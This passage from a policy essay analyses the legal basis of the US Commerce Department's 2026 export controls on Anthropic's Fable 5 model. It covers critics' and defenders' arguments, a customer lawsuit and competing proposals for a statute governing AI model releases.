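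The department could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. That reply also has a problem, according to the law review. The rules for foreigners in the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make answering questions a release either.

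The provisions the department cited also fit poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. Another lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That suits a frontier model better, but it doesn't settle whether using one is an export.

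Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was somewhat more sympathetic. He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, that the legal framework was plausible on its face. He argued that the government's case was clearest for controlling the parameters themselves, but that this would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not ordinary customers. It could also shut out researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Some answers might count as controlled technology because they contain information needed to build hacking tools. But the letter named whole models, so the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein also noted that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

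No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

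Developers can fear a power even when its legal basis is doubtful. Anthropic complied within hours, and the controls ended before any judge ruled on them. A company that expects to win in court after six months may still prefer to hold back a model for two weeks.

### Replies to the critics

The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission cited the order's clause against licensing, but the clause is too narrow to support that defence. It begins "Nothing in this section", so it only stops officials from treating Section 3 as the source of a licensing power. Section 5(a)(i), as printed in the Federal Register, preserves the authority other laws give agencies. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order without contradicting its text.

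Section 3(b)(i) lets developers ask whether a model is covered, so defenders can also argue that developers don't have to guess. This answers the complaint about the unknown threshold well if a company gets a prompt and reliable reply, but the order sets no deadline for replying. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have relied on the procedure in June, since the framework wasn't due until August. Learning that a model is covered also doesn't tell a developer what would satisfy officials. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post otherwise firmly on the critics' side, argued on 26 June that even the administration didn't seem to know which safeguards would make it comfortable with a broad release.

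The critics' case is weaker on whether the government can compel sharing. The order does not let officials fine a company for declining to share a model, and Just Security's commentators expect courts would quickly block a mandatory scheme without a statute behind it. Under a true licensing system, Anthropic would have needed permission before it released Fable 5 on 9 June. It released the model without permission, and the government had to find a legal power and use it. "Licensing" is therefore too strong a word for the legal arrangement, though a cautious company may act as if it needed a licence. Both cases predate the finished framework, so they are limited evidence of how officials have run the programme since August.

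Another reply is that the government may have to act in an emergency whether or not it has set a threshold. Officials learned of the Amazon report after Fable 5 was on sale, and no test of hacking ability before release would have revealed it. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the controls may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, or a misguided or disproportionate response. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model.

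This reply works against anyone who blames the June shutdown on the missing threshold, but officials still need to give reasons and choose a proportionate measure. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a standard way to evaluate security risks and for remedies short of withdrawal. For example, officials might have given Anthropic a deadline to block the jailbreak technique while the model stayed on sale. That would have been reasonable if the danger was as small as Anthropic believed, but not if Sacks was right that the jailbreak amounted to a working cyber weapon.

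### Disagreement over the remedy

Critics who agree that the present system is arbitrary disagree sharply about what should replace it. The R Street Institute objects to the government having power over releases at all. It considers vulnerabilities a normal part of software engineering and asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" for every time someone finds one. If the power itself is the problem, publishing a threshold would only make its use more predictable, and it would be better to keep the government out of release decisions.

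Others want the government to have the power, but under a statute. Anthropic believes officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The Brennan Center suggests that Congress could fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

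Under those rules, the public would have seen the government's grounds in June, and Anthropic could have challenged them in court. But a court that took a month to hear the case would have ruled after the controls had ended, so a statute would need short deadlines as well as a right to sue. It would also need public criteria for restricting a release, separate from the threshold for sharing, because a judge can't easily decide whether officials applied a standard correctly if they never stated one.

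Commentators in Just Security warn that making the current process mandatory could entrench the largest developers, who helped design it and have the best access to the White House. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the criteria in public, where smaller companies can object to them.
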